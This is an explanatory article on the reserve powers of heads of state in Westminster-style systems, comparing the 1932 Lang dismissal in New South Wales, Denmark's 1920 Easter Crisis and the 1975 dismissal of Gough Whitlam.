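# Reserve powers of monarchs and governors-general in constitutional crises

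## What are reserve powers, and why do ceremonial heads of state still hold them?

Reserve powers are the few powers that a monarch, governor-general or governor may use without the advice of the elected government or against it. They exist mainly in countries that took their system of government from Britain, such as Australia, Canada, New Zealand and many smaller states in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The people who hold these powers spend almost all their time on ceremony and on signing documents that ministers give them. In a crisis, though, they may dismiss a prime minister, as Australia's governor-general did in 1975, or refuse a prime minister's request for an election. Such episodes are rare and usually leave lasting bitterness. Constitutional lawyers still disagree about how many reserve powers there are.

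All these countries split between two people the jobs that the president of the United States does alone. The head of government, a prime minister (or a premier, in an Australian state or a Canadian province), governs with a cabinet of ministers. The head of state stays out of party politics and formally approves what the government does. In Britain the monarch is head of state. A governor-general does the job in the other countries that share the British monarch, and a governor does it in each Australian state. The powers belong to the local office. Hamer recounts in *Curiously ill-defined* that when Elizabeth II toured Australia in 1954, Prime Minister Robert Menzies wanted her to take part in formal government business, but the constitution gave all the relevant powers to the governor-general. Parliament had to pass a special act before she could use any of them.

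### Advice, confidence and supply

A head of state has extensive formal powers. Canada's constitution lets the governor-general choose and remove members of the Privy Council (the formal body of advisers to which cabinet ministers belong), summon and dissolve the House of Commons, appoint senators and judges, and approve or reject bills. Hamer remarks that nobody thinks the governor-general should do all of this at will. Conventions, which are unwritten constitutional rules that officeholders follow but courts do not enforce, prevent it. The central convention is that the head of state acts on the advice of ministers, which the head of state must normally follow. Gerard Brennan, a former chief justice of Australia, gave the reason in Independent Australia's *Pathway to a republic part 2*. When a governor-general acts on advice, the government bears the political consequences and answers to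 parliament.

That bargain holds only while ministers have the confidence of the elected lower house, meaning the support of a majority of its members. The following example is hypothetical.

A prime minister might govern in a lower house of 100 seats with 47 seats from their own party and 8 from a small ally, against 45 for the opposition. If the ally changes sides, the house can pass a motion of no confidence by 53 votes to 47. By convention the prime minister must then either resign or advise a dissolution, which ends the parliament so that the country can hold an election. If the prime minister asks for a dissolution only four months after the last election, the head of state could grant it, or could refuse because the opposition leader now appears to have 53 votes. After a refusal, the head of state could appoint the opposition leader once the prime minister resigns. If the prime minister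 will neither resign nor ask for an election, the head of state could dismiss the whole government.

A prime minister who expects a vote of no confidence might advise the head of state to prorogue parliament first. Prorogation ends the session and suspends sittings without an election, so the motion is never voted on. Meanwhile, the government still needs supply, parliament's approval of the funds it runs on. If supply expires on 30 June, a dispute that lasts into July leaves public servants without pay. Even a supply bill that both houses have passed needs royal assent, the head of state's formal approval, before it becomes law.

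A government can lose a vote without having lost parliament's confidence, because some of its members were ill or had left early for home. Anne Twomey, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Sydney and the leading modern writer on reserve powers, argues in *Parliament, the Executive and ViceRegal Reserve Powers* that a head of state should then give the government a reasonable time to win a fresh vote. Some Australian states with fixed parliamentary terms have set this period by law at eight days.

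### Which powers count

Twomey's *The Veiled Sceptre* (2018), which covers countries from Canada and Australia to Tuvalu and Nepal, sorts the reserve powers into three groups. Davidson's *Uncertainty and the Exercise of Reserve Powers* (2025) uses the same groups for Australia.

The "classic" powers are to appoint a chief minister (a general term for prime ministers and premiers), to dismiss one, and to refuse a dissolution. Hardly anyone disputes these, and Winterton (1993), in *Reserve Powers in an Australian Republic*, credited the governor-general with no others. The power to appoint usually goes unnoticed, because after most elections one party has a majority and the choice is obvious. It matters when no party has a majority, or when a departing prime minister recommends someone other than the successor the party has elected. Twomey argues in *The Unrecognised Reserve Powers*, a 2012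 lecture at Australia's High Court, that such a recommendation is not binding, because a prime minister who has resigned no longer answers to parliament for it.

The disputed powers are to refuse royal assent, to force a dissolution that no minister has asked for, and to summon or prorogue parliament. Part of the dispute is about the difference between declining to do something and doing it unasked. A head of state who refuses a prorogation leaves things as they were, whereas one who summons parliament against the prime minister's wishes takes a step for which no minister will answer. Courts have struggled with this too. In 1994 the prime minister of Solomon Islands admitted that he had no majority but carried on governing and would not advise that parliament meet. The governor-general dismissed him and summoned it, and the Court of Appeal held that the governor-general could do so without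 advice. Four years later, Twomey notes, the same court held that no such power existed.

Legal opinion on prorogation has shifted. Winterton wrote in 1993 that the governor-general could summon and prorogue parliament only on the prime minister's advice, though he wanted an Australian president to have discretion over both. After a fierce argument about a prorogation in Canada in 2008, more lawyers came to accept that a head of state may sometimes refuse one. At least one governor-general has acted on that view, according to the memoir of Malcolm Turnbull, Australia's prime minister until 2018, which Twomey (2020) cites in *The Reserve Powers in Times of Political Crisis*. The governor-general had warned Turnbull not to expect a prorogation while his government was temporarily in a minority. Such warnings rarely become public, so the number of open refusals probably understates how much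 the power matters.

The remaining reserve powers are varied. A head of state may refuse to break the law or the constitution, and may refuse advice that breaches the caretaker conventions, which stop a government from making major decisions around an election or after it has lost parliament's confidence. In an extreme case, under the doctrine of necessity, otherwise unlawful acts may be valid if constitutional government cannot return without them.

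### Why the powers survived

Reserve powers are the discretionary powers the British Crown kept after parliament and ministers took control of the others. Davidson, following the Canadian political scientist Bruce Hicks, traces them to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Politicians of the time agreed on who should control most of the Crown's discretionary powers, but for a few they could not agree on a suitable alternative to the Crown. Meanwhile, legal thinkers changed the justification for monarchy from God's choice to the people's, but left the institution largely unchanged.

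The reserve powers survived the eighteenth century, and elected governments have tolerated them since. The usual defence is that the head of state must act as an umpire when nobody is entitled to give advice, for instance when a government has fallen and the country needs a new prime minister. The Canadian scholar Eugene Forsey went further and called the reserve power an essential safeguard of democracy, which serves the purpose in Canada that written guarantees and courts serve in the United States.

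Winterton showed that responsible government, the system in which ministers hold office only while the lower house supports them, does not require a head of state with broad reserve powers. In Ireland, Germany and Japan the lower house in effect chooses the prime minister, and Austria's can vote to dissolve itself. These systems work with a weaker head of state or with one who has no discretion at all. He argued that reserve powers give flexibility in a crisis that nobody foresaw, but can be abused. He therefore wanted the head of state to have no power over any problem that parliament or the courts can deal with.

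Australia had the chance to write down rules for the reserve powers but did not. In March and April 1897, delegates from the colonies met in Adelaide and approved the Australasian Federal Convention's *Draft of a Bill to Constitute the Commonwealth of Australia*, which let the governor-general prorogue and dissolve parliament but did not mention ministers' advice. The delegates argued over whether unwritten conventions suited a written constitution. Edmund Barton, the lead drafter and later the first prime minister, insisted on treating the reserve powers as England did. According to Winterton, Barton also feared ridicule in London if the bill included conventions as well as law. Davidson adds that conventions were attractive because they can adapt to new kinds of crisis, and concludes that the powers stayed unwritten by reasoned choice. That seems a little generous, since fear of ridicule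 was one of the reasons.

Barton could leave the conventions out because everyone involved already knew them. A reader who doesn't know them gets a false picture of who governs, because written constitutions of this family refer to councils that "aid and advise" the governor-general and generally omit the cabinet. The wording also doesn't show which powers are discretionary. Some clauses give a power to the "Governor-General in Council", meaning on ministers' advice, and others to the governor-general alone. Hamer explains that this difference is a historical leftover and has little bearing on who decides. Crommelin (2015), in *Powers of the Head of State*, thinks the reliance on convention is misplaced and wants any future republic to specify its president's powers.

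Most monarchies of continental Europe write down more of the rules. They typically require countersignature, which means a royal act has no effect until a minister also signs it and takes responsibility for it, as in Article 106 of Belgium's constitution. Such a rule stops a monarch from acting alone, but it does not by itself make an unwilling monarch sign. Sweden went further in the 1970s and gave the speaker of parliament the task of proposing a prime minister, so its king now has no reserve powers. In Australia, Twomey points out, a minister generally countersigns the governor-general's formal acts but not royal assent, which is one reason lawyers disagree about whose advice governs assent.

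### How to judge a use

Where a constitution's text does not set out when a head of state may act alone, Twomey proposes starting from the principles that the reserve powers serve. In 2012 she named responsibility, the rule of law and necessity as these principles.

Ministers' advice binds the head of state because ministers answer to an elected house, and it stops being binding once they have lost that house's confidence. This principle of responsibility accounts for all the classic reserve powers and also applies to caretaker governments. In February 1968 the premier of South Australia, Don Dunstan, recommended a new governor days before a state election, which breached the caretaker conventions. British ministers, who then advised the Queen on such posts, delayed the appointment until after the vote. Dunstan lost office and the new premier chose somebody else.

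Under the rule of law, the head of state must obey the law like everyone else. Ellis Clarke, the first president of Trinidad and Tobago, reasoned that the head of state first asks whether the law allows an act, and that ministers have something to advise on only if it does. But few governors are lawyers, and courts exist to settle such questions. In practice, a governor in doubt asks the government's law officers. If they say the act is lawful, the governor may go ahead, and ministers bear the responsibility. Twomey considers refusal defensible when the law officers admit the act is illegal, when the government will not supply legal advice or does not deny the breach, or when no court can hear the matter.

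Necessity is the most dangerous of the three, because it can override the law. Twomey found that even a stable country like Australia came close to needing it in 2016, when the High Court heard a challenge to the rule that closes the electoral rolls a week after the formal call of an election. The government's lawyers at first argued that if the rule fell, the whole electoral act fell with it. Parliament had already dissolved, so there would have been no law for electing a new parliament and no sitting parliament to pass one. Twomey saw two ways out. The governor-general could have summoned the old parliament to pass a new law. Or, if the government and opposition both agreed, the governor-general could have told officials to run the election on amended rules, with a firm promise that the next parliament would validate them. The court rejected the challenge, so neither was needed. Twomey's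 condition for any such act is that it must lead back to constitutional government. Otherwise, she warns, necessity becomes a "legal fig-leaf" for throwing the constitution away.

By 2018 Twomey had added the separation of powers and representative government, the principle that the people's elected members should prevail. She argues more broadly, and most plainly in *Author Interview*, against sorting powers into "rigid boxes". These categories came from a handful of famous crises and an understandable wish to limit discretion, and they can produce perverse results. If prorogation is not classed as a reserve power, a prime minister on the verge of defeat could suspend parliament, and the head of state would have to help. The duty to follow advice exists to make ministers answer to parliament, but here it would let them avoid doing so. On Twomey's approach, the power to refuse exists in that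 situation and disappears when the government clearly has its majority.

Twomey concedes that most commentators accept only the classic powers and regard talk of others as mischievous or even dangerous. A harder problem is that her principles can conflict. When parliament passes a bill against the government's wishes and ministers advise the head of state to refuse assent, responsible government seems to favour the ministers, while representative government favours the bill. Twomey sides with the bill, and her reasoning is good, since ministers who have just lost the vote are poorly placed to claim the house's authority. But a fixed list of powers would at least give the governor-general and the prime minister more certainty. Under her approach, the governor-general has to rank the principles alone, perhaps within hours, and the prime minister cannot know the ranking in advance.

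## Why did dismissing a government succeed in New South Wales in 1932 and fail in Denmark in 1920?

Between the world wars, a governor and a king each dismissed a government that had a majority in the lower house, which should normally protect a government from dismissal. In May 1932 Sir Philip Game, the governor of New South Wales, dismissed the premier, Jack Lang, whose Labor party held 55 of the 90 seats in the lower house. Game appointed the opposition leader, who won the election a month later, and the dismissal stood. In March 1920 King Christian X of Denmark dismissed his prime minister, Carl Theodor Zahle. Within a week the king had to give up the ministers he had chosen to replace Zahle's, while crowds outside his palace called for a republic.

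### Lang's default and the Commonwealth's response

Lang won office in October 1930, as the Depression was cutting wool and wheat prices. H. V. Evatt, a High Court judge, recounts in *The King and His Dominion Governors* (1936) that Lang proposed to a conference of Australian governments in February 1931 that they stop paying interest to British bondholders until Britain eased Australia's debt as the United States had eased Britain's. The Lang Plan, as it became known, would also have cut interest on domestic debt to 3 per cent and abandoned the gold standard. The other governments preferred to cut spending.

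Lang then stopped paying the interest on New South Wales's debts. Under an agreement that gained constitutional force in 1929, the Commonwealth (Australia's federal government) had taken over the states' debts, and each state paid it the interest. When New South Wales defaulted, the Commonwealth had to pay the bondholders itself and try to recover the money. On 27 April 1932 the prime minister, Joseph Lyons, told parliament that New South Wales owed £2,730,541, or £2,225,200 after deducting what the Commonwealth owed the state (Hansard, *House of Representatives*, 1932). He expected the net figure to reach £5.7 million by the end of June.

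The Commonwealth of Australia used its *Financial Agreements Enforcement Act 1932*, which became law on 12 March, to recover the debt. The federal auditor-general first certified how much a state owed. If both houses of the federal parliament then resolved that the matter was urgent, the state taxes they had listed became payable to the federal treasurer. Paying the treasurer settled the tax, and anyone who paid the state instead still owed the money. A state minister or official who accepted such a payment committed an offence, and banks had to hand over the state's balances on demand. The Commonwealth had to apply to the High Court within two months to confirm the debt, but it could collect in the meantime.

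New South Wales challenged the Act at once. In the High Court of Australia's *New South Wales v. The Commonwealth [No. 1]* (1932), its counsel objected that the Commonwealth could seize a state's revenue before any court had heard the state, when it could have sued for the debt like other creditors. The Commonwealth's counsel asked whether it was reasonable to suppose that the Commonwealth had taken on the states' debts with no way of making them pay. On 6 April the judges upheld the seizure provisions by four votes to two, with Evatt among the dissenters. Edward McTiernan, one of the majority, had been attorney-general in Lang's first cabinet, according to a report of the judgment in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive of old newspapers. On 22 April the court refused to let the state appeal to the Privy Council in London or to stop the banks from handing over its money.

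Lang's government held back income tax assessments so that taxpayers had no new bills for the Commonwealth to collect. On 12 April his cabinet sent all departments a circular telling officials to stop drawing cheques, accept only cash or bearer cheques, and forward the takings to the state treasury. Lang also withdrew £1 million from the bank, according to Museums of History NSW's *13 May 1932*. The Commonwealth responded with Proclamation No. 42, which ordered state officials to deal with certain revenue as the federal treasurer directed. Officials could not obey both the circular and the proclamation.

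By late April the state government had stopped paying child endowment, and 450 employees of the department that paid it faced losing their jobs.

### Game's letters

Game had already refused to dismiss Lang in 1931. In March, Lang advised him to appoint more members to the upper house, the Legislative Council, which was blocking Lang's bills. Game declined and suggested that perhaps he should dismiss the ministry. Three days later he wrote to Lang that dismissal would have been entirely wrong, because people would think the King's representative was taking sides. By July, according to an article in Papers Past, others had asked Game to dismiss Lang and he had refused. In November he appointed 25 Labor nominees to the Council, too few to give Lang control of it. Conservatives resented Game's patience, while Lang reportedly tried to have London recall him.

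On 12 May 1932 Game wrote to Lang about the circular, which was by then a month old. He thought it directed public servants to break federal law, and he asked Lang to prove it was lawful or withdraw it, and to answer by eleven the next morning. Lang replied that he could not possibly withdraw it. The two men met that afternoon, and Game then wrote that Lang had neither admitted nor denied the breach. He said that if ministers could not carry on essential services without breaking the law, his "plain duty" was to find ministers who could, and the present ones ought to resign. Lang answered that if this was a request for his resignation, he refused it. In his last letter, Game told Lang that he was seeking other advisers.

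Lang had also just introduced a tax of 10 per cent on the value of every mortgage, payable within 14 days and aimed mainly at banks and insurance companies. Both state houses had passed the bill by the early hours of 13 May. That day representatives of British mortgage lenders asked Game to refuse royal assent, and the federal parliament rushed through an act meant to cancel the tax. Game never gave assent, but he did not mention the bill in his letters, and the only ground he stated for the dismissal was the circular.

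Game appointed Bertram Stevens, who led the main opposition party, the United Australia Party, which had about 20 supporters in the lower house. Stevens had the house prorogued before it was due to sit again on 17 May, so it never voted on him. Game dissolved it on 18 May and the state voted on 11 June. Lang's party fell from 55 seats to 24. The United Australia Party won 41 seats, its ally the Country Party won 23, and candidates endorsed by both won two more. Lang's party still took 40 per cent of the vote, more than any other party.

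### Should Game have left it to the courts?

Evatt thought that Game had taken over a judge's job. No court had decided whether Proclamation 42 was valid or whether the circular breached it, though several courts could have done so. If the circular was illegal, a judge could have issued an injunction ordering Lang and everyone acting on it to stop. Game could reasonably have insisted that Lang have the proclamation tested in court. Evatt concluded that a governor can hardly justify dismissal by pointing to a breach of the law when a competent court could rule on it and enforce its ruling. He did not say that Game had breached his duty, because nobody had defined that duty. The lack of a definition was one reason he wanted the reserve powers written into law.

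Albert Piddington, president of the state's Industrial Commission, resigned in protest and made much the same argument more heatedly. He said Game had in effect made himself a court, when the constitution gives federal judicial power only to judges. Sir Edward Mitchell, a senior barrister who debated the matter with him in public, partly agreed. He wrote that Game should not have judged the circular's legality himself if it had stood alone, but that it was the last in a series of attempts to evade laws the court had upheld. Evatt replied that Game had never given that reason.

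Arthur Berriedale Keith, then the best-known authority on the constitutions of the British dominions, eventually sided with the governor. In February 1932 he regretted the suggestion that Game might dismiss Lang, because the courts had adequate authority to deal with the default, and he warned that a governor who misjudged public opinion would be finished. By mid-April, after the High Court's ruling, he had changed his advice. *Lang's Dilemma*, a *New Zealand Herald* report on Papers Past, quotes him as saying that Lang's illegal acts gave Game the right, "and indeed the obligation", to consider whether Lang could stay. After the dismissal Keith called it "fairly justified", in part because he thought the mortgage tax was meant to hurt Lang's political opponents.

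Evatt accused Keith of contradicting himself, arguing that if courts could enforce the debt in February, they could also enforce it in May. The accusation is unfair to the April interview, because Lang had an arguable legal case in February, but by April he had lost it and was trying to make the judgment ineffective. Evatt has a stronger argument about the mortgage tax, which had nothing to do with the reason Game gave for dismissing Lang.

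It is harder to say whether an injunction would have worked. Lang had sidestepped each ruling, but he had not disobeyed a court order addressed to him, so nobody knows whether he would have obeyed one. There was also more time than Game's deadline implied. The High Court had ruled on the Enforcement Act's validity less than four weeks after it passed, and the state had supply until the end of May. But the state was running out of money to pay its public servants, and an injunction would not have provided any.

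One of Twomey's grounds for refusing an illegal act is that the government does not deny the breach. This helps Game a little, since he noted in writing that Lang had not denied it. But the ground applies when ministers ask a governor to do something unlawful, and Lang's circular went from the cabinet to the departments without needing anything from Game. Evatt's argument is stronger on this point, because dismissing a ministry is a much larger step than declining to sign a document, and Game took it before anyone had tried the smaller remedy.

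An older case partly supports Evatt. In January 1914 the South African government deported ten labour leaders without legal authority. The governor-general, Lord Gladstone, kept his ministers in office on their promise to ask parliament to legalise the deportations, and the colonial secretary in London defended him. Evatt inferred that the Crown should generally not interfere where a legislature can legalise ministers' acts afterwards. The parliament of New South Wales could not have done this for Lang, because he was accused of breaking federal law, but the courts could have ruled on the accusation.

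Game's own remedy also involved illegality. Lang had been passing supply for short periods, probably to make dismissal harder, and the last of it ran out on 31 May. According to Evatt, Stevens governed for most of June without legal authority for most of the money he spent. Keith defended such spending, arguing that a governor can normally count on parliament to approve it later. He may be right, but Lang's supporters could fairly have asked why Game tolerated unlawful spending by one premier a few weeks after dismissing another for breaking the law.

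Some defenders of Game appealed to public opinion instead. Before the dismissal, the constitutional lawyer William Harrison Moore had argued that Lang no longer represented the state, because its voters had turned against his policy at the federal election of December 1931. Evatt replied that Australians had never treated a federal result as a reason to cut short a state parliament. Labor had swept New South Wales in the federal election of 1929, and nobody thought that the state's non-Labor government should leave office a year early. Evatt also refused to count Stevens's victory as proof that Game was right. Almost any government would lose an election at some point in its term if its opponents could pick the date, and the dismissal itself would turn some loyal voters against the premier. The Danish case supports his argument.

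### Denmark's Easter Crisis

Denmark lost the duchy of Slesvig (Schleswig in German) to Prussia and Austria in the war of 1864. After Germany's defeat in 1918, the peace settlement let two zones of the duchy vote on which country to join. The northern zone voted on 10 February 1920, and about 75 per cent chose Denmark. Because the zone voted as a single block, three towns with German majorities also became Danish, according to the Royal Danish Library. The second zone, which included the city of Flensburg, voted district by district on 14 March. About 20 per cent chose Denmark, and no district had a Danish majority.

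Christian X wanted Denmark to recover more than northern Slesvig. Jespersen's *Christian X og Sønderjylland* uses the king's own notes to show that he considered Slesvig indivisible and its return a matter of family honour. His grandfather Christian IX, who was born in the duchy, had been king when Denmark lost it. Zahle's foreign minister, Erik Scavenius, wanted only the mainly Danish north, because a large German minority would cause unrest and Germany might one day be strong again. In November 1918 Scavenius told the king that the danger with him was that he made policy with his heart rather than his head, and four days later he apologised for his manner. In May 1919 the king assured the finance minister that he did not intend to pursue a personal policy behind parliament's back. That October he confided to a newspaper editor that he did not expect Zahle's ministers still to be in office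 when Slesvig was returned, since only clean hands should receive it.

The quarrel reached a crisis on 10 March 1920, four days before the second vote. A large crowd had marched to the palace to demand Flensburg whatever the result, and the king had told them from the balcony that he understood their feelings. Zahle and Scavenius asked him to ban further demonstrations in the palace square. He refused, and complained that the ministry kept rejecting his demands for an election. Zahle warned him that he would be in a very awkward position if the government left, because it had a parliamentary majority. At the previous election, Zahle's Social Liberals had won 32 of the 140 seats in the lower house, the Folketing, and the Social Democrats who supported them had won 39, for a total of 71.

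On 29 March 1920, King Christian X dismissed the Danish government. The constitution gave him the legal right to do so, as the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies at Swarthmore College, acknowledges. Since 1901, however, governments had depended on the support of the lower house, a practice Christian had never been comfortable with, according to the royal house's own account, *The Story of King Christian X* (Kongehuset, 2012). Many Social Liberals and Social Democrats regarded the dismissal as unconstitutional.

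By one o'clock the Social Democrats' newspaper was selling an extra edition with a headline that accused the king of a coup d'état. According to *The Easter Crisis*, an account by Copenhagen's Workers' Museum, the party's leader, Thorvald Stauning, hurried back from his summer cottage, met the union leaders that evening, and led a deputation to the palace before midnight. They told the king that unless he reinstated Zahle, they would propose a general strike the next morning. The king refused, and at four in the afternoon of 30 March he appointed his own lawyer, Otto Liebe, to lead a cabinet whose only task was to hold an election.

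The strike threat was weaker than it looked. On the night of 30 March union negotiators reached an agreement with the employers that seemed to meet most of the unions' demands, which would have made it hard to get members to strike. Many workers opposed a strike anyway. Stauning knew that the agreement weakened his position, but he was careful not to show it when he spoke to the unions' general meeting on 31 March. He also resisted colleagues who wanted to strike at once. At the palace, demonstrators shouted "Republic" and "Down with Christian", and somebody fired a shot. The king let Liebe do most of the talking. He and Liebe wanted above all to avoid a strike, and were ready to negotiate about anything else if Stauning would withdraw the threat.

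Both sides gave way. On 5 April, after talks with the party leaders, the king replaced Liebe's cabinet with a neutral one under Michael Pedersen Friis, a senior official. The new cabinet dissolved parliament with the parties' consent. The unions did not get Zahle back. Denmark voted on 26 April, and Zahle's party fell from 32 seats to 17. The Social Democrats gained three, but the two parties together now had only 59. The next prime minister was Niels Neergaard of Venstre, the farmers' liberal party. Within six weeks of the dismissal, the king had the election and new government he had wanted, but not Flensburg, which stayed German.

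### Why the outcomes differed

In both places, an election followed the dismissal almost equally quickly and voters rejected the dismissed government, so neither the speed of the election nor its result can explain why only the New South Wales dismissal succeeded.

| | New South Wales, 1932 | Denmark, 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Default on interest and defiance of federal law | Disagreement over the border and the timing of an election |
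| Alleged breach of law by ministers | Yes, though no court had ruled on the circular | None |
| Seats behind the government | 55 of 90 | 71 of 140 at the previous election |
| Replacement | Leader of the main opposition party | The king's own lawyer, then a neutral official |
| Public reaction | Celebrations, large Labor rallies, a judge's resignation | Mass demonstrations and the threat of a general strike |
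| Dismissal to polling day | 29 days | 28 days |
| Dismissed party's seats | 55 to 24 | 32 to 17 |

The grounds for dismissal mattered a good deal. Game could point to a federal act that the High Court had upheld and to a premier who would not say that he was obeying it. Christian acted because he preferred his own policy to his ministers'. Voters in the second zone had rejected that policy by about four to one a fortnight earlier, so he could not claim to speak for the people whose future was in dispute. Even Danes who did not much like Zahle could see that the king was overruling an elected government because he disagreed with it.

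In Denmark, the choice of Liebe as the replacement made the suspicion worse, because he had no party behind him and his connection to the king was personal. In New South Wales, Stevens led a party that was willing to take responsibility for the dismissal before the voters, and the federal government supported him.

Game also faced a divided opposition. Labor had split in 1931, and its federal leader, the former prime minister James Scullin, rejected Lang's policy of repudiation, though he objected to the Lyons government's methods too. Lang did not try to stay in office. He campaigned instead, and reportedly drew 200,000 people to a single meeting in Sydney. The dismissal pleased investors, and Time reported that prosperous Sydney diners jumped up cheering at the news. In Denmark the labour movement was united, at least in public, and could hurt the whole country within days.

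Two cases are too few to show which of these differences was decisive. A governor with a good legal reason might still have had to retreat before a united labour movement, and a king with a poor one might have survived if his opponents had been split. But in both cases the dismissed government lost the next election, and the Danish king still lost his political role. An election win is therefore poor evidence that a dismissal was legitimate, as Evatt argued.

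### What became of the power in each country

Game was popular when he left Sydney in January 1935, according to *Popular Governor* in Papers Past. No governor has dismissed an Australian premier since, but the law of New South Wales did not change to prevent it, and the dismissal remained a precedent that a later head of state could use because it had succeeded.

Christian X kept his throne but gave up politics. The royal house dates the change in his public image, from "a politicizing monarch" to a national symbol, to July 1920, when he rode a white horse over the old border into the reunited territory. No Danish monarch has since dismissed a government against its will.

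Denmark's 1953 constitution still provides, in section 14, that the king appoints and dismisses the prime minister and the other ministers, with a minister's countersignature. Section 15 put the practice of 1901 into law. A minister must leave office after losing a vote of no confidence in the Folketing, and a prime minister who loses one must either ask for the whole government's dismissal or call an election. The constitution does not expressly forbid the king to dismiss a government that has lost no such vote. The rule against doing so rests on convention, as it did when Christian broke it.

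## How was the Whitlam government dismissed in 1975, and was it justified?

On 11 November 1975 Sir John Kerr, Australia's governor-general, dismissed the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, whose Labor Party had a majority in the House of Representatives. Kerr acted because the Senate, the upper house, would not pass the budget, and Whitlam would neither resign nor call an election for the House. He did not accuse Whitlam of defying the law, the accusation Game had made against Lang. Kerr appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, in Whitlam's place. Fraser lost a vote of no confidence that afternoon but won a landslide election a month later.

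### The deadlock over supply

Under section 53 of the Australian constitution, the Senate may not introduce or amend bills that fund the ordinary work of government, but it may reject them or delay voting on them. Britain's House of Lords lost its power over money bills in 1911. Parliament of Australia's *The crisis of 1974-75* sets out the dispute over whether a convention stopped the Senate from using its power. Gareth Evans, later a Labor minister, counted 139 occasions when a Senate without a government majority had passed money bills, and none when it had rejected one. The Senate's defenders replied that it had rejected tax bills, and that state upper houses had refused supply. Whitlam had recognised no such convention in opposition. In 1970 he announced that Labor would vote against the budget in both houses, and said that "our purpose is to destroy this Budget and to destroy the Government".

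Labor took office in December 1972 with 26 of the 60 Senate seats. In March 1974 Whitlam's government tried to gain another seat by offering the post of ambassador to Ireland to Vince Gair, a disgruntled Queensland senator from a small party. If Gair resigned in time, Queensland would elect six senators instead of five, and Labor would probably win three of them. Twomey recounts in Bar News' *Sir Maurice Byers Lecture 2020* (2020) that Queensland's premier had the state governor issue the orders for a five-seat election while other senators kept Gair occupied with prawns and beer so that he wouldn't resign. The opposition, a coalition of the Liberal and Country parties, used the affair to justify holding up supply until Whitlam faced the voters.

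Whitlam accepted the challenge and advised a double dissolution, which is followed by an election for every seat in both houses. Section 57 allows one when the Senate has refused a bill from the House twice, at least three months apart. He won in May 1974 with a House majority of five, but the new Senate had 29 Labor senators, 29 from the coalition and two others. Kerr became governor-general in July.

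Labor then lost two Senate seats without an election. Since 1949, when a senator died or resigned, the state's parliament had always chosen a replacement from the same party. In February 1975 Whitlam's attorney-general, Senator Lionel Murphy, left for the High Court, and the New South Wales parliament replaced him with an independent. After a Labor senator from Queensland died, that state's parliament chose a man who opposed Whitlam. If Labor had kept both seats, the Senate would have been evenly split and could neither have voted to delay the budget nor passed it. Rodan (2025) blames the dismissal on two breaches of convention, both involving the Senate. Madden and Laing (2025), in *The dismissal*, note that Australians voted in a 1977 referendum to require that a replacement come from the same party.

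On 14 October 1975 the minerals minister, Rex Connor, resigned for misleading parliament about negotiations for overseas loans. The next day, according to *October 1975*, an online chronology, Fraser announced that the Senate would delay the budget until Whitlam called an election. On 16 October the Senate resolved not to proceed with the two main spending bills until the government faced an election. The House passed the bills again on 22 and 29 October, and the Senate deferred them both times. Opinion polls moved towards the government. On 3 November Fraser offered to pass the bills if Whitlam would hold an election by May 1976, and Whitlam refused.

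Meanwhile, the government was spending money that parliament had approved for the first five months of the financial year. By early November, the money looked likely to run out before 30 November, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Double dissolutions*.

### 11 November 1975

At 9 a.m. Whitlam told Fraser that unless the opposition agreed to pass the budget, he would advise Kerr to hold an election for half the Senate, which was due by the end of June 1976. The election would have let voters choose who held the two seats Labor had lost and elect the first senators for Australia's territories, so Whitlam had some hope of a friendlier Senate. He phoned Kerr and arranged to see him at one o'clock. Labor's members of parliament endorsed the plan unanimously.

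Kerr then rang Fraser, the leader of the opposition. According to Fraser's account in the Museum of Australian Democracy's *Act III*, Kerr asked whether Fraser, as caretaker prime minister, would secure supply, advise an election for both houses, start no new policies and open no inquiries into Whitlam's government, and Fraser agreed to everything. Kerr later disputed this version of the call. If Fraser was right, he knew about the coming dismissal hours before Whitlam did.

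Fraser reached Government House first. An official showed him into a sitting room, and an aide had Fraser's driver move the car around the corner. Whitlam did not see it when he arrived with the papers for the half-Senate election. Before he could present them, Kerr handed him a letter ending his appointment. The Canberra Times puts this at 1.01 pm and the online chronology at 1.15. According to a note on the letter, which the National Archives of Australia holds, Whitlam was at the Lodge, his official residence, by 1.20.

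Kerr then offered Fraser the post on conditions that Fraser confirmed in writing. Fraser would immediately try to get the Senate to pass the spending bills, and then advise a double dissolution. Until the election he would run a caretaker government that made no appointments or dismissals and started no new policies. Kerr swore him in at about 1.30.

Whitlam went home to the Lodge for lunch, called in several ministers and advisers, told them "We've been sacked", and discussed tactics for the House. Nobody contacted Labor's senators. Reg Withers, the coalition's Senate leader, saw that they did not know about the dismissal. Labor's Senate leader, Ken Wriedt, wanted the budget passed and was puzzled that Withers now seemed willing. Wriedt learned of the dismissal as the vote began and, with no time to think of an alternative, moved that the bills be passed. The Senate passed them a few minutes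 before 2.34 pm, when Fraser told the House that he was prime minister.

The House had just censured Fraser by 63 votes to 56, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Votes and Proceedings* (1975). It now rejected his motion to adjourn by 64 to 55, then passed Whitlam's motion of no confidence in him by 64 to 54. Whitlam's motion also asked the Speaker, Gordon Scholes, to advise Kerr to ask Whitlam to form a government. Whitlam argued that the deadlock was over because the budget had passed, so the elected government could continue.

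At 3.15 Scholes suspended the sitting and asked to see Kerr, whose office eventually offered him an appointment at 4.45. At 4.30 Kerr dissolved both houses. His secretary read the proclamation from the steps of Parliament House as a crowd chanted, and Whitlam told the crowd that nothing would save the governor-general.

Kerr could not base the double dissolution on the budget, because the three months that section 57 requires had not passed. He relied instead on 21 other Labor bills that Fraser's side had twice blocked in the Senate. Kerr avoided using the disputed power to force a dissolution by dismissing Whitlam, who would not ask for one, and appointing Fraser, who would.

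Scholes wrote to the Queen the next day. He called Kerr's refusal to see him before the dissolution an act of contempt for the House and asked her to restore Whitlam. On 17 November her private secretary replied that only the governor-general could commission an Australian prime minister, and that "it would not be proper for her to intervene in person".

### How the plan could have failed

Kerr needed the Senate to pass the budget that afternoon. If he had dissolved parliament before it passed, he would have caused the shortage of money he had dismissed Whitlam to prevent. If he had not dissolved parliament, the House would have gone on sitting with a majority against his new prime minister. Twomey argues that Labor's senators could have used procedural tactics to delay the bills, as the coalition had done for weeks, and that Kerr could easily have ended up reinstating Whitlam and losing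 his own post. Harry Evans, then a young Senate officer, was so sure of this risk that he bet a colleague Kerr would not dismiss Whitlam. Evans lost the bet because Whitlam went to lunch without telling his senators, which Kerr could hardly have expected. Evans and Twomey both concluded that probably neither Kerr nor Whitlam had thought through what parliament would do.

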